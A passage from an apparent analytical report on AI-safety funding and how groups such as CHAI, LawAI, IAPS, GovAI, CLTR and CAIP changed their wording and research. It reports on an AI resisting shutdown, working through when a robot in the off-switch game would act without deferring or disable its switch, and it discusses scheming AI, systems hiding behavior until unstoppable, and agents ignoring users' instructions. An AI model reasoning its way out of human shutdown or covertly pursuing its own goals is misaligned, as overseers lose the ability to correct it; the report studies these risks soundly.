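The topics suggested on the grant page are optional. They include how a machine could learn people's values from text and video, and how to write an objective that contains a vague term such as "health" or "death." Others are how human values fit together when people are inconsistent, and how to trade off one person's values against another's. A philosopher or a roboticist could work on any of these without thinking about extinction, although the grant is listed under Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks.

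On the page, Open Philanthropy forecast a 50 percent chance that, two years later, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. The grant averaged only $1.1 million a year, so CHAI needed other money to spend that much. The pages for the later grants do not report whether the forecast came true. A center could also reach that level of spending and reputation without making AI any safer.

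In November 2019 Open Philanthropy added $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. In 2021 it renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years, more than twice the annual rate of the first grant. The renewal was meant to let CHAI expand its research and student training on the risks of advanced AI. The three grants total $17.7 million. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* gives a total of just over $17.1 million by June 2022, probably because Open Philanthropy revised the renewal amount in April 2024. The EA Forum text also lists nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so at least one other donor shared the original concern.

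### How a fear of extinction becomes a two-player game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), one of CHAI's best-known papers, turns the fear of losing control of machines into a mathematical problem that computer scientists can solve. It begins with Alan Turing's 1951 suggestion that people might keep machines in their place by turning off the power at strategic moments. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, even without a survival instinct, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee.

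The paper, which Russell co-wrote and Open Philanthropy helped fund, reduces this to a game between a robot and a human. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure whether a planned action would be good. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A rational human who knows the action's value will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Leaving the off switch working and deferring to the human is therefore worth (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6, which is 4 more than acting at once.

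In general, let *U* be the action's value to the human and π(*U*) the probability that the human allows it. The gain from deferring is

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the expected value. The last term is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better. With a rational human, the formula becomes

Δ = min(E[*U* | *U* > 0] × Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × Pr(*U* < 0)).

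In the example, this is the smaller of 10 × 0.6 = 6 and 10 × 0.4 = 4, which is again 4. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot believes the action could turn out either well or badly. This is because the human's decision gives the robot free information about the action, which cannot make a rational decision worse.

This result is the basis of what CHAI calls its new model of AI. In the standard model, engineers give a machine a fixed objective. In CHAI's model, the machine is uncertain what people want and treats their behavior as evidence. Researchers who accept this model need ways to infer preferences from behavior, mathematical descriptions of how people make mistakes, and algorithms fast enough to use. Those are ordinary research problems, and a student can spend a doctorate on one of them.

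### Where the result fails

The result depends on the human choosing well. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring in the example is then worth 6 − 10*e*, and the robot does better by acting at once if *e* exceeds 0.4. The table shows results for different values of both *e* and the robot's confidence.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Value of deferring to a human who errs 20% of the time |
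|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

In this example, the robot should defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot. This rule is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

Their own model of error is more forgiving, because their human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

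Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

Here π′ measures how sharply the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to leave the off switch working when it is less certain of the action's value and when the human is more discerning. It has a reason to disable the switch if it is confident and expects the human to overrule it often.

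The bottom row of the table is the most worrying if the robot's certainty is mistaken. CHAI's *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) concedes that a system that wrongly believes it knows people's preferences perfectly can still resist shutdown, and says only that the paper has "taken a bite out of" the problem. Designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty makes the robot lose more of its usefulness when it has more actions to choose from, so a company selling a capable system would have a commercial reason to make it more confident.

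*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a later CHAI paper, found that a perfectly rational human is not enough either. In its game, each side knows something the other does not. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting files, and only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system. Code written for the old system is worth +3 there and −1 on the new one, where it fails harmlessly. Code written for the new system is worth +5 there but −5 on the old one, where it crashes the computer. All four combinations are equally likely.

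If the assistant always asks first, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an expected value of 1. The expected value can rise to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking the user, even though they share the same goal. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often.

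Garber and colleagues' paper about deleting files bears on the risk of human extinction because, as they note, the shutdown problem matters most for powerful AI systems, which may know a great deal that people do not. The paper, which also came from CHAI and has Russell as a co-author, removes a reassurance that CHAI's earlier paper had seemed to offer.

### A year of CHAI's papers

Much of CHAI's other work is harder to connect to loss of control. The *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) counts 54 papers between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. One, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, concerns a central part of the donor's fear. Another, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, introduced an exam for language models, which AI companies later used to show how capable their products were.

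The *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023), which covers May 2022 to April 2023, names 22 different works under Russell and the graduate students. The table groups this sample by subject, based mainly on the works' titles.

| Subject | Works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, or harm from AI agents | 2 | *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* |
| Learning what people want, predicting their behavior, or making AI honest and robust | 8 | *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* |
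| Social media, weapons and other policy problems | 4 | *Emotional and Political Effects of Twitter's Ranking Algorithm* |
| General AI methods and measurements | 8 | *Optimal conservative offline RL with general function approximation* |

Of the 22 works, only two are mainly about the danger that led to the funding. Another eight address parts of the problem that CHAI believes it must solve to prevent that danger. In one of the eight, CHAI researchers and their collaborators beat Go programs that play better than any human, using a strategy so silly that, in the report's words, no human would fall for it. This is good evidence that a system can seem reliable and still have a serious flaw. The eight works in the last row might help with safety someday, but so might most machine learning research.

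The sample probably understates how much of Open Philanthropy's money went to safety. CHAI's lists include work that its members did with other funding and with colleagues elsewhere, so Open Philanthropy did not necessarily pay for a given paper on general methods.

Much of CHAI's work on present-day problems concerns social media. In 2022 Russell presented *recommender systems*, which choose what people see online, as a control problem that already exists. Their objective is to maximize engagement, and companies have struggled to fix the resulting harm piece by piece. CHAI hired Jonathan Stray, who works on these systems, as a senior scientist. He co-wrote a brief to the US Supreme Court arguing that platforms should be liable for their part in causing harm, whatever type of algorithm they use. The 2023 report also credits Russell with helping to get recommender systems classified as "high-risk"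 in the European Union's draft AI Act.

The comparison between recommender systems and advanced AI is partly sound. Micah Carroll, a doctoral student, worked with Russell and others on estimating and penalizing the ways a recommender changes what its users want. A feed that makes its users easier to please raises its score without serving them better, much as the system in Karnofsky's example tampers with its reward sensor. But a company can turn its feed off whenever it likes. It keeps the feed running because it would lose money otherwise, and research on how a machine might resist shutdown does not help with that.

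CHAI's more recent work is similarly mixed. Its news page, where most items are from 2024 and 2025, lists papers on handling conflicting human feedback and making language models flatter their users less, a proposed definition of political neutrality for AI, and an essay on machines and caregiving. The work closest to the off-switch game, by Khanh Nguyen, Benjamin Plaut, Tu Trinh and Mohamad Danesh, puts the idea behind that game into practice. They studied *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but proves wrong in new situations. They found that a system could mostly avoid this by requesting help when it is uncertain, though current methods have substantial weaknesses. They also built a set of tests for deciding when a system should act alone and when it should hand control to an expert.

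### Academic rewards or a growing field

Students may write the ordinary papers because conferences and hiring committees reward such work, as the drift explanation predicts. Or the papers may be a sign that AI safety has joined mainstream computer science, as Open Philanthropy hoped in 2016.

CHAI's choice of mainstream conferences does not count as drift. In 2020 Russell wrote that CHAI aimed most of its papers at the most selective of these conferences because it did not want its model to stay within a "small and cloistered AI safety community." CHAI also worked to make the subject respectable by saying openly in its papers and talks that it wanted to reduce risk.

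But that policy explains CHAI's choice of venues better than its choice of topics. A paper on learning human preferences brings safety research to a mainstream conference, while a paper on a faster general method adds to the kind of work already presented there. Academic rewards are a simpler explanation for most of the eight general papers, which make up about a third of the sample.

CHAI sometimes counts research as relevant to its goals on grounds so loose that almost any work on robots and people would qualify. In its 2020 report, CHAI lists 33 of 44 papers by Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford professor who collaborated with CHAI as a student, as directly related to its goals. It highlights one about how self-driving cars could reduce traffic jams, on the grounds that many people and many AI systems will someday interact, perhaps catastrophically.

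The careers of CHAI's students are better evidence for field-building, because they show what people chose to study after leaving. Rohin Shah made the kind of change the donor was paying for. He began his doctorate in programming languages, switched to AI safety, joined CHAI in 2017 and then went to work on safety at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of the off-switch paper, became a professor at MIT. In 2025 his Algorithmic Alignment Group published papers on extending CHAI's model, on the risks of AI models that anyone can download, and on deepfake abuse. Adam Gleave joined FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, and opened an alignment workshop in San Diego in 2025. Not everyone stayed in the field, and one graduate joined Cruise, a self-driving car company.

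CHAI's annual workshop grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 150 in 2020 and more than 200 in 2023. Just over half of the 2020 participants reported making significant changes to their work because of the workshop, but this figure relies on their own accounts, and CHAI chose its guests largely from people already interested in the subject.

Researchers elsewhere also took up the off-switch game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out the robot's best choice for any pattern of human error and any belief the robot might hold, and showed that this choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. CHAI also brought an idea from outside academia into a mainstream journal. MIRI researchers had conjectured that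 two programs able to inspect each other could reach stable mutual trust. Andrew Critch began a rigorous proof at MIRI and took it through peer review at CHAI, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019.

The center has therefore helped to build a field, but it has not achieved its larger aim of replacing the standard model. Companies usually train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare or rate the system's answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. Like CHAI's model, RLHF has a system learn from people, but it does not make the system keep track of its uncertainty about what they want. Gleave said in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that no law requires companies to use RLHF, but "you'd just be at a disadvantage if you didn't." Companies adopt a method that improves their products without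 being urged to, but CHAI's model still needs advocates because the caution it builds into a system can make the system less useful.

### What Russell says in public

Russell's public statements are much blunter than the titles of CHAI's papers. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* explained the danger to general readers, and Open Philanthropy paid a publicity firm $17,000 to promote it. In a 2020 debate, he defended the motion that trying to build true AI is among the greatest existential dangers people now face. He gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. In early 2023 he advised the British Foreign Office on existential risk from AI, and that spring he signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the largest AI systems. In June 2026 he warned again of existential danger and said humanity was losing control of AI, according to the German news report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung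 der Menschheit* (2026).

CHAI's director has also campaigned for years to ban autonomous weapons, a danger that already exists, so his public work covers more than extinction. But he clearly still cares about the original concern and speaks about it openly. His speeches differ in tone from his students' papers partly because a lecture can warn of a danger without the proof or measurement that a paper requires.

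The warnings are weaker evidence about the center as a whole, because a student there who writes about recommender systems or faster algorithms does not necessarily share Russell's priorities. CHAI's focus also has not been tested by a change of leader, as CSET's was when Matheny left. CHAI's *Our People* page still listed Russell first among the faculty in September 2026. If his successor were a distinguished computer scientist with no particular fear of advanced AI, research like the ten papers in the sample that bear on loss of control would be the most likely to change, because research like the other twelve could continue as before.

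## How AI governance groups changed their wording and their work

Stuart Russell has warned publicly about advanced AI for most of CHAI's history, but AI governance groups have been less consistent. Since 2018, several have replaced phrases like "existential risk" and "future generations" in their mission statements with "security," "resilience" and "competitiveness." A group that still studies the same subjects may only have found a better way to talk to officials, but one that has also changed its subjects may be doing work that its early donors never meant to fund. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing a group's mission statement with its research.

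### From future generations to the rule of law

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has changed its wording the most. The idea came from an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in 2018. Its founders first called it the Legal Priorities Project, and when they announced it in 2020, they said they would focus on "the protection of future generations." Its first research agenda listed AI beside synthetic biology and institutional design, and left space governance and animal law for later.

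By 2022 the project said its purpose was to mitigate existential risk and promote the flourishing of future generations. Two of its founders, Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter, wrote a paper on what people ordinarily mean by "existential risk." The project thought the answer might help lawmakers.

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the largest donors to effective altruist causes. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, so it is hard to tell which event changed a group's wording.

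In its report on 2022, the Legal Priorities Project found that legal scholars and policymakers were less receptive to explicitly longtermist work after FTX collapsed, but took AI more seriously after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The project considered this new interest in AI only partly good news, because some policymakers might now act on AI's power while ignoring *misalignment*, in which a system pursues goals its designers did not intend.

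The project dropped longtermism but planned to spend more of its time on existential risk, especially from AI, which suggests it was not only trying to please its audience. It would study American law more closely, because it thought an American company would probably build transformative AI if it came soon. It would also write more short reports for decision-makers and start no major new research on general legal protection for future generations, where it expected diminishing returns. Its reasons included the new mood among policymakers, forecasts that transformative AI would arrive sooner, and growing agreement on useful measures, such as safety tests and controls on computing power.

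LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* now describes the group's mission as promoting "security, welfare, and the rule of law in the age of AI." One team advises on American policy, another works on the European Union's AI Act, and a third develops more speculative ideas, such as AI agents that follow the law. The subjects have changed as much as the wording. In 2021 the project published a working paper on constitutional protection for future generations, whereas LawAI's European team now studies how officials can enforce rules for general-purpose AI models. A donor who feared AI would probably welcome that change, but one who had paid for legal research on the long-term future in general might not.

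LawAI still calls its work "legal infrastructure for transformative AI," keeping the funder's term. On its current page about its origins, LawAI writes that its founders looked for "the most impactful areas for legal research," considered pandemics and institutional design, and concluded that AI mattered most. The page does not mention effective altruism, existential risk or future generations. LawAI has not hidden its past, since its old reports are still public, but an official who read only the current page would not learn why the founders ranked AI first.

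### One research team under three descriptions

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) changed its wording more than the topics it worked on. It began as a team at Rethink Priorities, a research organization with close ties to effective altruism. That team was part of the organization's Longtermism department, according to Snodin's *The Rethink Priorities Existential Security Team's Strategy*. In June 2023, Aird and colleagues wrote in *RP's AI Governance and Strategy team* that the team worked "to reduce catastrophic risks related to AI."

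The team took its new name a few months later. IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* gives the mission as "reducing risks related to the development & deployment of advanced AI systems." The word "catastrophic" no longer appeared, but the passage on computing power was almost unchanged.

In 2025 the new US administration asked for comments on a planned AI Action Plan. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the institute's research as work that "enhances national competitiveness and mitigates emerging risks." Its comments were about building trust in American AI, denying advantages to adversaries and preparing to adapt as the technology changed. The institute's current description of itself, *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, places its work "at the intersection of AI, national security, and geopolitics."

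The table compares the subjects IAPS listed at each stage.

| Subject | June 2023, at Rethink Priorities | Launch as IAPS | Current description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Effects of US export controls; controls built into chips | Effects of US export controls and possible changes to them | Enforcement of export controls; controls built into chips; supply chain security |
| China and other countries | China's relations with the West; AI in China | The same, plus international rules for the most advanced AI | US–China competition; the ability of governments to deal with AI |
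| US regulation | Advice to better-connected organizations | Standards, regulations and legislation | No separate team |
| Conduct of AI companies | Safety measures that companies could adopt | No separate team | No separate team |
| Defense and public safety | No separate team | No separate team | Cyberattacks, reliable AI for high-stakes uses, and preparation for emergencies |

IAPS's work has dealt with computing power and China at every stage. In 2023 Erich Grunewald was already investigating whether Chinese buyers could smuggle in large numbers of controlled chips. The change of administration therefore cannot explain why IAPS studies export controls, though it probably explains why the group began to mention competitiveness.

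The stated reasons for the work have changed more. In 2023 Onni Aarne studied mechanisms in chips that could restrict dangerous uses of AI and let developers make verifiable claims about their systems. IAPS now lists such mechanisms alongside technical ways to enforce American export controls. Rival countries could use chips that report their own activity to check that each was keeping an agreement, or one country could use them to keep chips from another. Both uses might require much the same engineering, but a donor worried about an arms race would care a great deal which came first.

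The clearest loss is the separate team on AI companies. In 2023 it was drafting recommendations on isolating digital systems and shutting AI models down safely, the subjects on IAPS's list that were closest to loss of control. The launch statement describes three teams but then refers to "the above four areas," so this team may have been deleted late in drafting. Joe O'Brien, who had worked on those recommendations, stayed and in May 2026 wrote *After Mythos*, a report on how Washington should respond to the most advanced AI. The report has the phrase "national security playbook" in its subtitle (O'Brien 2026, summary).

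Many of the changes were deliberate. In a post, Aird and colleagues listed what their team had learned since October 2022. They concluded that it should pay more attention to domestic regulation and to governments, do more work that bore directly on decisions, and advocate somewhat more for particular proposals. To do that, it needed a stronger "brand" among people outside its existing network. In the meantime, its specialists on US regulation would advise contacts who already had "mainstream credibility." Aird warned that the post was written quickly and might not represent everyone on the team, but it does describe a plan.

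IAPS's funder described the institute's work differently from IAPS itself. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support* records a grant of $2,916,898 under potential risks from advanced AI, the same category as its grants to CSET.

### GovAI's growing interest in the economy

GovAI's early wording was close to its main funder's. It was then part of the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom led at Oxford, and its *About us* page described its focus as "the political challenges arising from transformative AI." The page also listed more immediate subjects, including malicious use and China's AI strategy, so GovAI has been interested in security from the start.

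GovAI left Oxford University in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. In its relaunch announcement, it said that its mission "remains the same" and that it was dedicated to "helping humanity navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI." It wanted research fellows who cared deeply about AI's long-run effects. In a later, undated statement, GovAI described its central focus as "threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security," including more extreme threats in the future. It also supported research on unemployment, inequality, privacy and unaccountable companies.

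GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* states the mission more plainly still, as helping institutions "make better AI governance decisions." The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) returned to the language of the relaunch but replaced "humanity" with "decision-makers" as those GovAI was helping through the transition. The later wording is more modest and probably more accurate, since GovAI's readers are mostly officials and companies.

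Of the groups considered here, GovAI has moved furthest toward studying the ordinary effects of AI. In 2025 its researchers studied how the US Department of Labor could measure AI's effect on jobs. Others estimated that language models could directly affect 17 percent of the tasks done by an average American company's workforce, or 47 percent if the company partly integrated the models into its software. In a randomized trial, AI tools made people 34 to 140 percent more productive on most of the legal tasks tested. Amelia Michael found little difference in cost between a large data center in the United States and one in the United Arab Emirates.

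When Holden Karnofsky made the case for Open Philanthropy's AI grants in 2016, he gave unemployment and inequality a lower priority than catastrophe. Research on them is therefore somewhat removed from the original motive, and research on American competitiveness, which GovAI also plans to study in 2026, is even more so. But GovAI has kept its original agenda too. In 2025 its research staff grew from 11 to 17, and it set up new teams on risk management and on threats from advanced models. Anton Korinek was already leading its work on economics at the time of the relaunch.

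GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, explains the wider agenda differently. He writes that when the group began, the most impressive AI systems were "more or less toys," and the idea that AI would transform the world within decades was speculative. He thinks that transformation has now begun. If he is right, a study of jobs in 2025 is a study of the early stages of transformative AI, and changes in AI explain the wider agenda as much as changes in GovAI's interests do. This is a fair defense of the economic work as preparation for large changes, but it does not make the work relevant to the risk of losing control of AI.

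Even GovAI's work on catastrophe now measures harm in expected deaths and dollars, as ordinary policy analysis does. In December 2025 Luca Righetti estimated how much AI could increase the risk of bioterrorism. He supposed that AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. Righetti estimated the harm at 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

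These figures imply an average of 12,000 / 0.0085, or about 1.4 million, deaths in each such epidemic, which would be a global catastrophe but nowhere near extinction. A government economist can compare 12,000 expected deaths a year with the toll from road accidents or air pollution. It is much harder to make that comparison with a small chance of human extinction. Such estimates also leave out whatever makes extinction worse than the deaths it involves, which longtermist donors consider most of the harm.

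### From uncontrolled AI to a register of incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, used mild language well before FTX collapsed. Its report *Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021) urged Britain to improve its "resilience to extreme risks." Toby Ord was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute and had written *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. CLTR's mission has hardly changed since, and its *About* page names research on existential risk and some ideas from effective altruism among its influences. But its agenda has narrowed. The EA Forum once listed climate change as one of the group's three subjects, and CLTR now places extreme climate impacts outside its focus.

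CLTR's work on incident reporting shows how a concern about uncontrolled AI can become a proposal that a government department could adopt. In 2016, Karnofsky gave the example of a system that tampers with its own reward, a flaw that might never appear in testing. A regulator can do little about a hypothetical flaw in a future system. But aviation and medicine have long had authorities that collect reports of failures and investigate them to help prevent more. A government that did this for AI might notice early signs of dangerous behavior while the consequences were still small.

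Before Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, Shaffer Shane argued in *AI incident reporting* that the government needed a system for reporting AI incidents. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents involving AI since 2014, but the responsible ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had no central, up-to-date record of them. Shaffer Shane argued that a reporting system would show how AI was causing harm in practice, help officials coordinate their response to major incidents, and give early warning of larger harms, which the institute could use in its risk assessments.

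The paper covers a wide range of incidents. Highly capable models might discriminate against people, or AI agents might be misaligned. Public services might wrongly stop someone's benefits or misjudge a student's exam. Criminals or propagandists might misuse AI, for example to develop a biological weapon. AI companions and therapists might manipulate the people who trust them or give dangerous advice. The paper cites a chatbot that encouraged a Belgian man to end his life in 2023.

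Shaffer Shane recommended three steps. The government should first report failures in its own use of AI, perhaps by expanding its existing algorithmic transparency standard. It should ask regulators and experts where the most worrying gaps are. The ministry should build the capacity to monitor and investigate incidents, possibly with a pilot database that would cover the most urgent gap first and later collect reports from all of Britain's regulators.

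People with different fears could support this plan. A welfare campaigner would get a record of wrongly stopped benefits, and a researcher worried about misaligned agents would get an early warning system. The plan resembles what Stix and Maas called an incompletely theorized agreement, and it has the weakness they described. The first step, which Shaffer Shane called "low-hanging fruit," covers only public services. A government could take that step, announce that it has an incident system and never collect a report about a misaligned agent.

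The plan also depends on milder failures coming before dangerous ones. Near misses in aviation are instructive because they resemble crashes. But an AI system that can hide its behavior until it can no longer be stopped might leave nothing to report. If weaker systems first make clumsy attempts to do this, a register could be very valuable.

CLTR also addressed more immediate harms, including in a paper by Shaffer Shane on the near-term impact of AI on disinformation. By September 2025 the group's language had moved back toward emergencies. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker summarizes a CLTR report from that month on whether Britain was ready for major AI security incidents, such as disruption to critical infrastructure.

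### "Safety" leaves the official names

Governments were changing their vocabulary at about the same time. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The US Commerce Department then renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as PubKGroup's *Commerce Rebrands Its AI Safety Institute* reports. NIST, the US standards agency, also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI consortium, citing "newly expanded goals," according to MLex's *US NIST renames AI consortium and seeks new members*.

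The governance groups depend on these institutes, which read their reports, hire their alumni and sometimes pay for their research. DiMaggio and Powell's theory would predict that the groups would copy the institutes' language. The timing only partly supports this. CLTR was writing about resilience in 2021, and the team that became IAPS was studying export controls in 2023. The new official names may have encouraged groups to say "security" more often, but they came too late to explain why these two groups chose their subjects.

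The British institute's work also changed less than its name might suggest. Its director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's mission had "sharpened and accelerated" that year. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* still says the organization is dedicated to "AI safety and security research" and exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. The institute has studied more than 30 leading systems, with tests that cover cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. It also funds a project with "loss of control" in its name.

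### Loss of control returns to the agenda

RAND had worked on defense for decades before anyone funded it to study AI. Its 2024 experiment on biological attacks dealt with misuse by people. In July 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) addressed one of the donors' least conventional fears, that people could lose control of an AI system. It presented the problem in terms an emergency planner would recognize, as a possible source of disruption to essential services and infrastructure. Meanwhile, the groups that began with that fear were adopting the language of security.

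Loss of control over AI became a more prominent subject in Britain in early 2026. On February 3 CLTR published a report on how the government could manage the risk. Later that month a parliamentary question asked whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious threats, would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister replied that the government kept all the risks in the register under review, and that the 2025 edition had already referred to AI as a chronic risk (Jarvis 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). A chronic risk is a lasting pressure, whereas an acute risk is a sudden emergency. Whether loss of control is classed as acute matters in practice, because departments prepare differently for emergencies.

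In April, Shaffer Shane returned to incident reporting but focused only on misaligned agents, which the earlier paper had mentioned alongside bias and discrimination. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for public evidence of *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its designers did not intend. They called scheming "a potentially catastrophic risk." They argued that laboratory tests can show that a model is capable of scheming, but that the behavior may not occur in ordinary use. Such tests also cannot detect a loss of control as it happens, they argued, so they collected real cases.

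CLTR also runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which AISI funds. Since November 2025, it has tracked AI systems that act independently of their users. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that the observatory logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice June's total. The observatory relies on users' posts on X, so the increase could reflect more misbehavior, more people using AI agents or more people posting about them. Nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many agents were in use, so the count is better evidence that such cases occur than that they are becoming more likely.

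CLTR may have waited to return to loss of control until officials were ready to listen, or it may have written more about the subject because examples involving AI agents had started to appear. Both explanations fit its mission statement, which stayed nearly the same throughout, so the return does not show that the milder language of earlier years was a tactic.

Discussing loss of control is also still different from discussing extinction. The observatory can count a case because an agent ignored one user's instructions, even if no lasting damage followed. Someone who read that count every month could see uncontrolled AI as a growing problem of product reliability, which is much less serious than what Ord or Russell had in mind.

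## Whether funders favor groups that avoid talk of extinction

The governance groups may have softened their wording to reach officials, but some critics suspect that donors also rewarded them for it. If donors required mild language, groups that spoke openly about extinction should have had more trouble raising money than otherwise similar groups. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small Washington organization that closed in 2025, at first seems a clear example.

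### An open campaign for a licensing law

CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers with no political experience. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that its mission was to urge Congress "directly and openly" to pass strong AI safety laws. Its staff worried most about biological weapons, a gradual loss of human power to machines, and an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly build ever more capable successors. Many of the congressional staffers they met had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe.

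CAIP published a model bill in April 2024 and, a year later, a version designed to appeal more to Republicans. Developers of the most advanced AI would need private audits, and a small government office could block a system's release if it found the audit inadequate. Groups of people could sue after an AI disaster that cost them at least $1 billion. CAIP did not call for a pause in AI development, but it wanted the government to be able to impose one.

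CAIP averaged about six full-time staff and held 406 meetings with congressional staff in just under two years. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed. CAIP was the only listed endorser of a bill to spend $5 million on ways for DNA suppliers to check their customers. A former employee who wrote reports for CAIP concluded that nobody really knew how much difference the group had made, because it had mostly been building relationships for later.

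Even CAIP talked about more than catastrophe. It held briefings on AI in music and education because they attracted staffers it would not otherwise have met. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, complained to Green-Lowe that CAIP was confusing unreliable AI with AI that could wipe out humanity, and feared that it would give up its honesty to gain influence. Green-Lowe pointed him to three recent articles in which CAIP had plainly stated its fear of extinction. So at least one potential funder doubted CAIP because it seemed too willing to compromise its message, the opposite of what the critics suspect.

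### Why the money ran out

Green-Lowe said CAIP had cost its donors about $2 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Jaan Tallinn's giving, had backed it more than once. In the spring of 2025, Green-Lowe announced that CAIP would close within 30 days unless it found more money. Michael Dickens gave $10,000, but no large donor contributed, and CAIP had stopped work by June.

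Green-Lowe then published CAIP's rejection letters from funders. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skill and thought its lobbying record too weak. It also said it set an especially high bar for lobbying groups because of their tax treatment and "heightened sensitivities." Longview Philanthropy wrote that it knew of more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter. None of the funders objected in these letters to CAIP's warnings of catastrophe. But a funder with that objection might not have put it in writing, and the phrase "heightened sensitivities" is vague enough that it could include one.

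In his 2025 series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe argues that funders neglect advocacy because most of their staff are researchers. Looking up the careers of grantmakers at five large AI safety funders, he found one clear expert in political advocacy, five people who might qualify, and ten with a little political experience. He counted each possible expert as half an expert and each of the ten as 15 percent of one, for a total of 5 experts, against the equivalent of 19 researchers. The weights are his own, and the count doesn't show whether the grantmakers' backgrounds determined their decisions, since someone with ten years' experience in Congress might also have declined to fund CAIP.

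The former employee at first held a similar view but later partly abandoned it. Several people who knew the funders said that CAIP's own failings explained most of its trouble. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two members of the founding team left early. One was Thomas Larsen, a co-founder with good connections in AI safety, who left in the spring of 2024. Green-Lowe came to think that funders had given Larsen's departure far too much weight. That would be a poor reason to reject a group, but it is unrelated to the group's candor.

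CAIP's ambition may have hurt it too. One donor told Green-Lowe that it considered how much good a group's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing. Suppose a sweeping law is worth 1,000 units of benefit and a modest one is worth 10. Raising the modest law's chances by 2 percentage points produces 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 units of expected benefit. If CAIP raised the sweeping law's chances by 0.01 points, it would produce 0.1 units, but at 0.05 points it would produce 0.5. The comparison can therefore depend on a difference in probability that nobody can measure. A donor who distrusts such small chances will prefer modest proposals, whether or not their supporters mention extinction.

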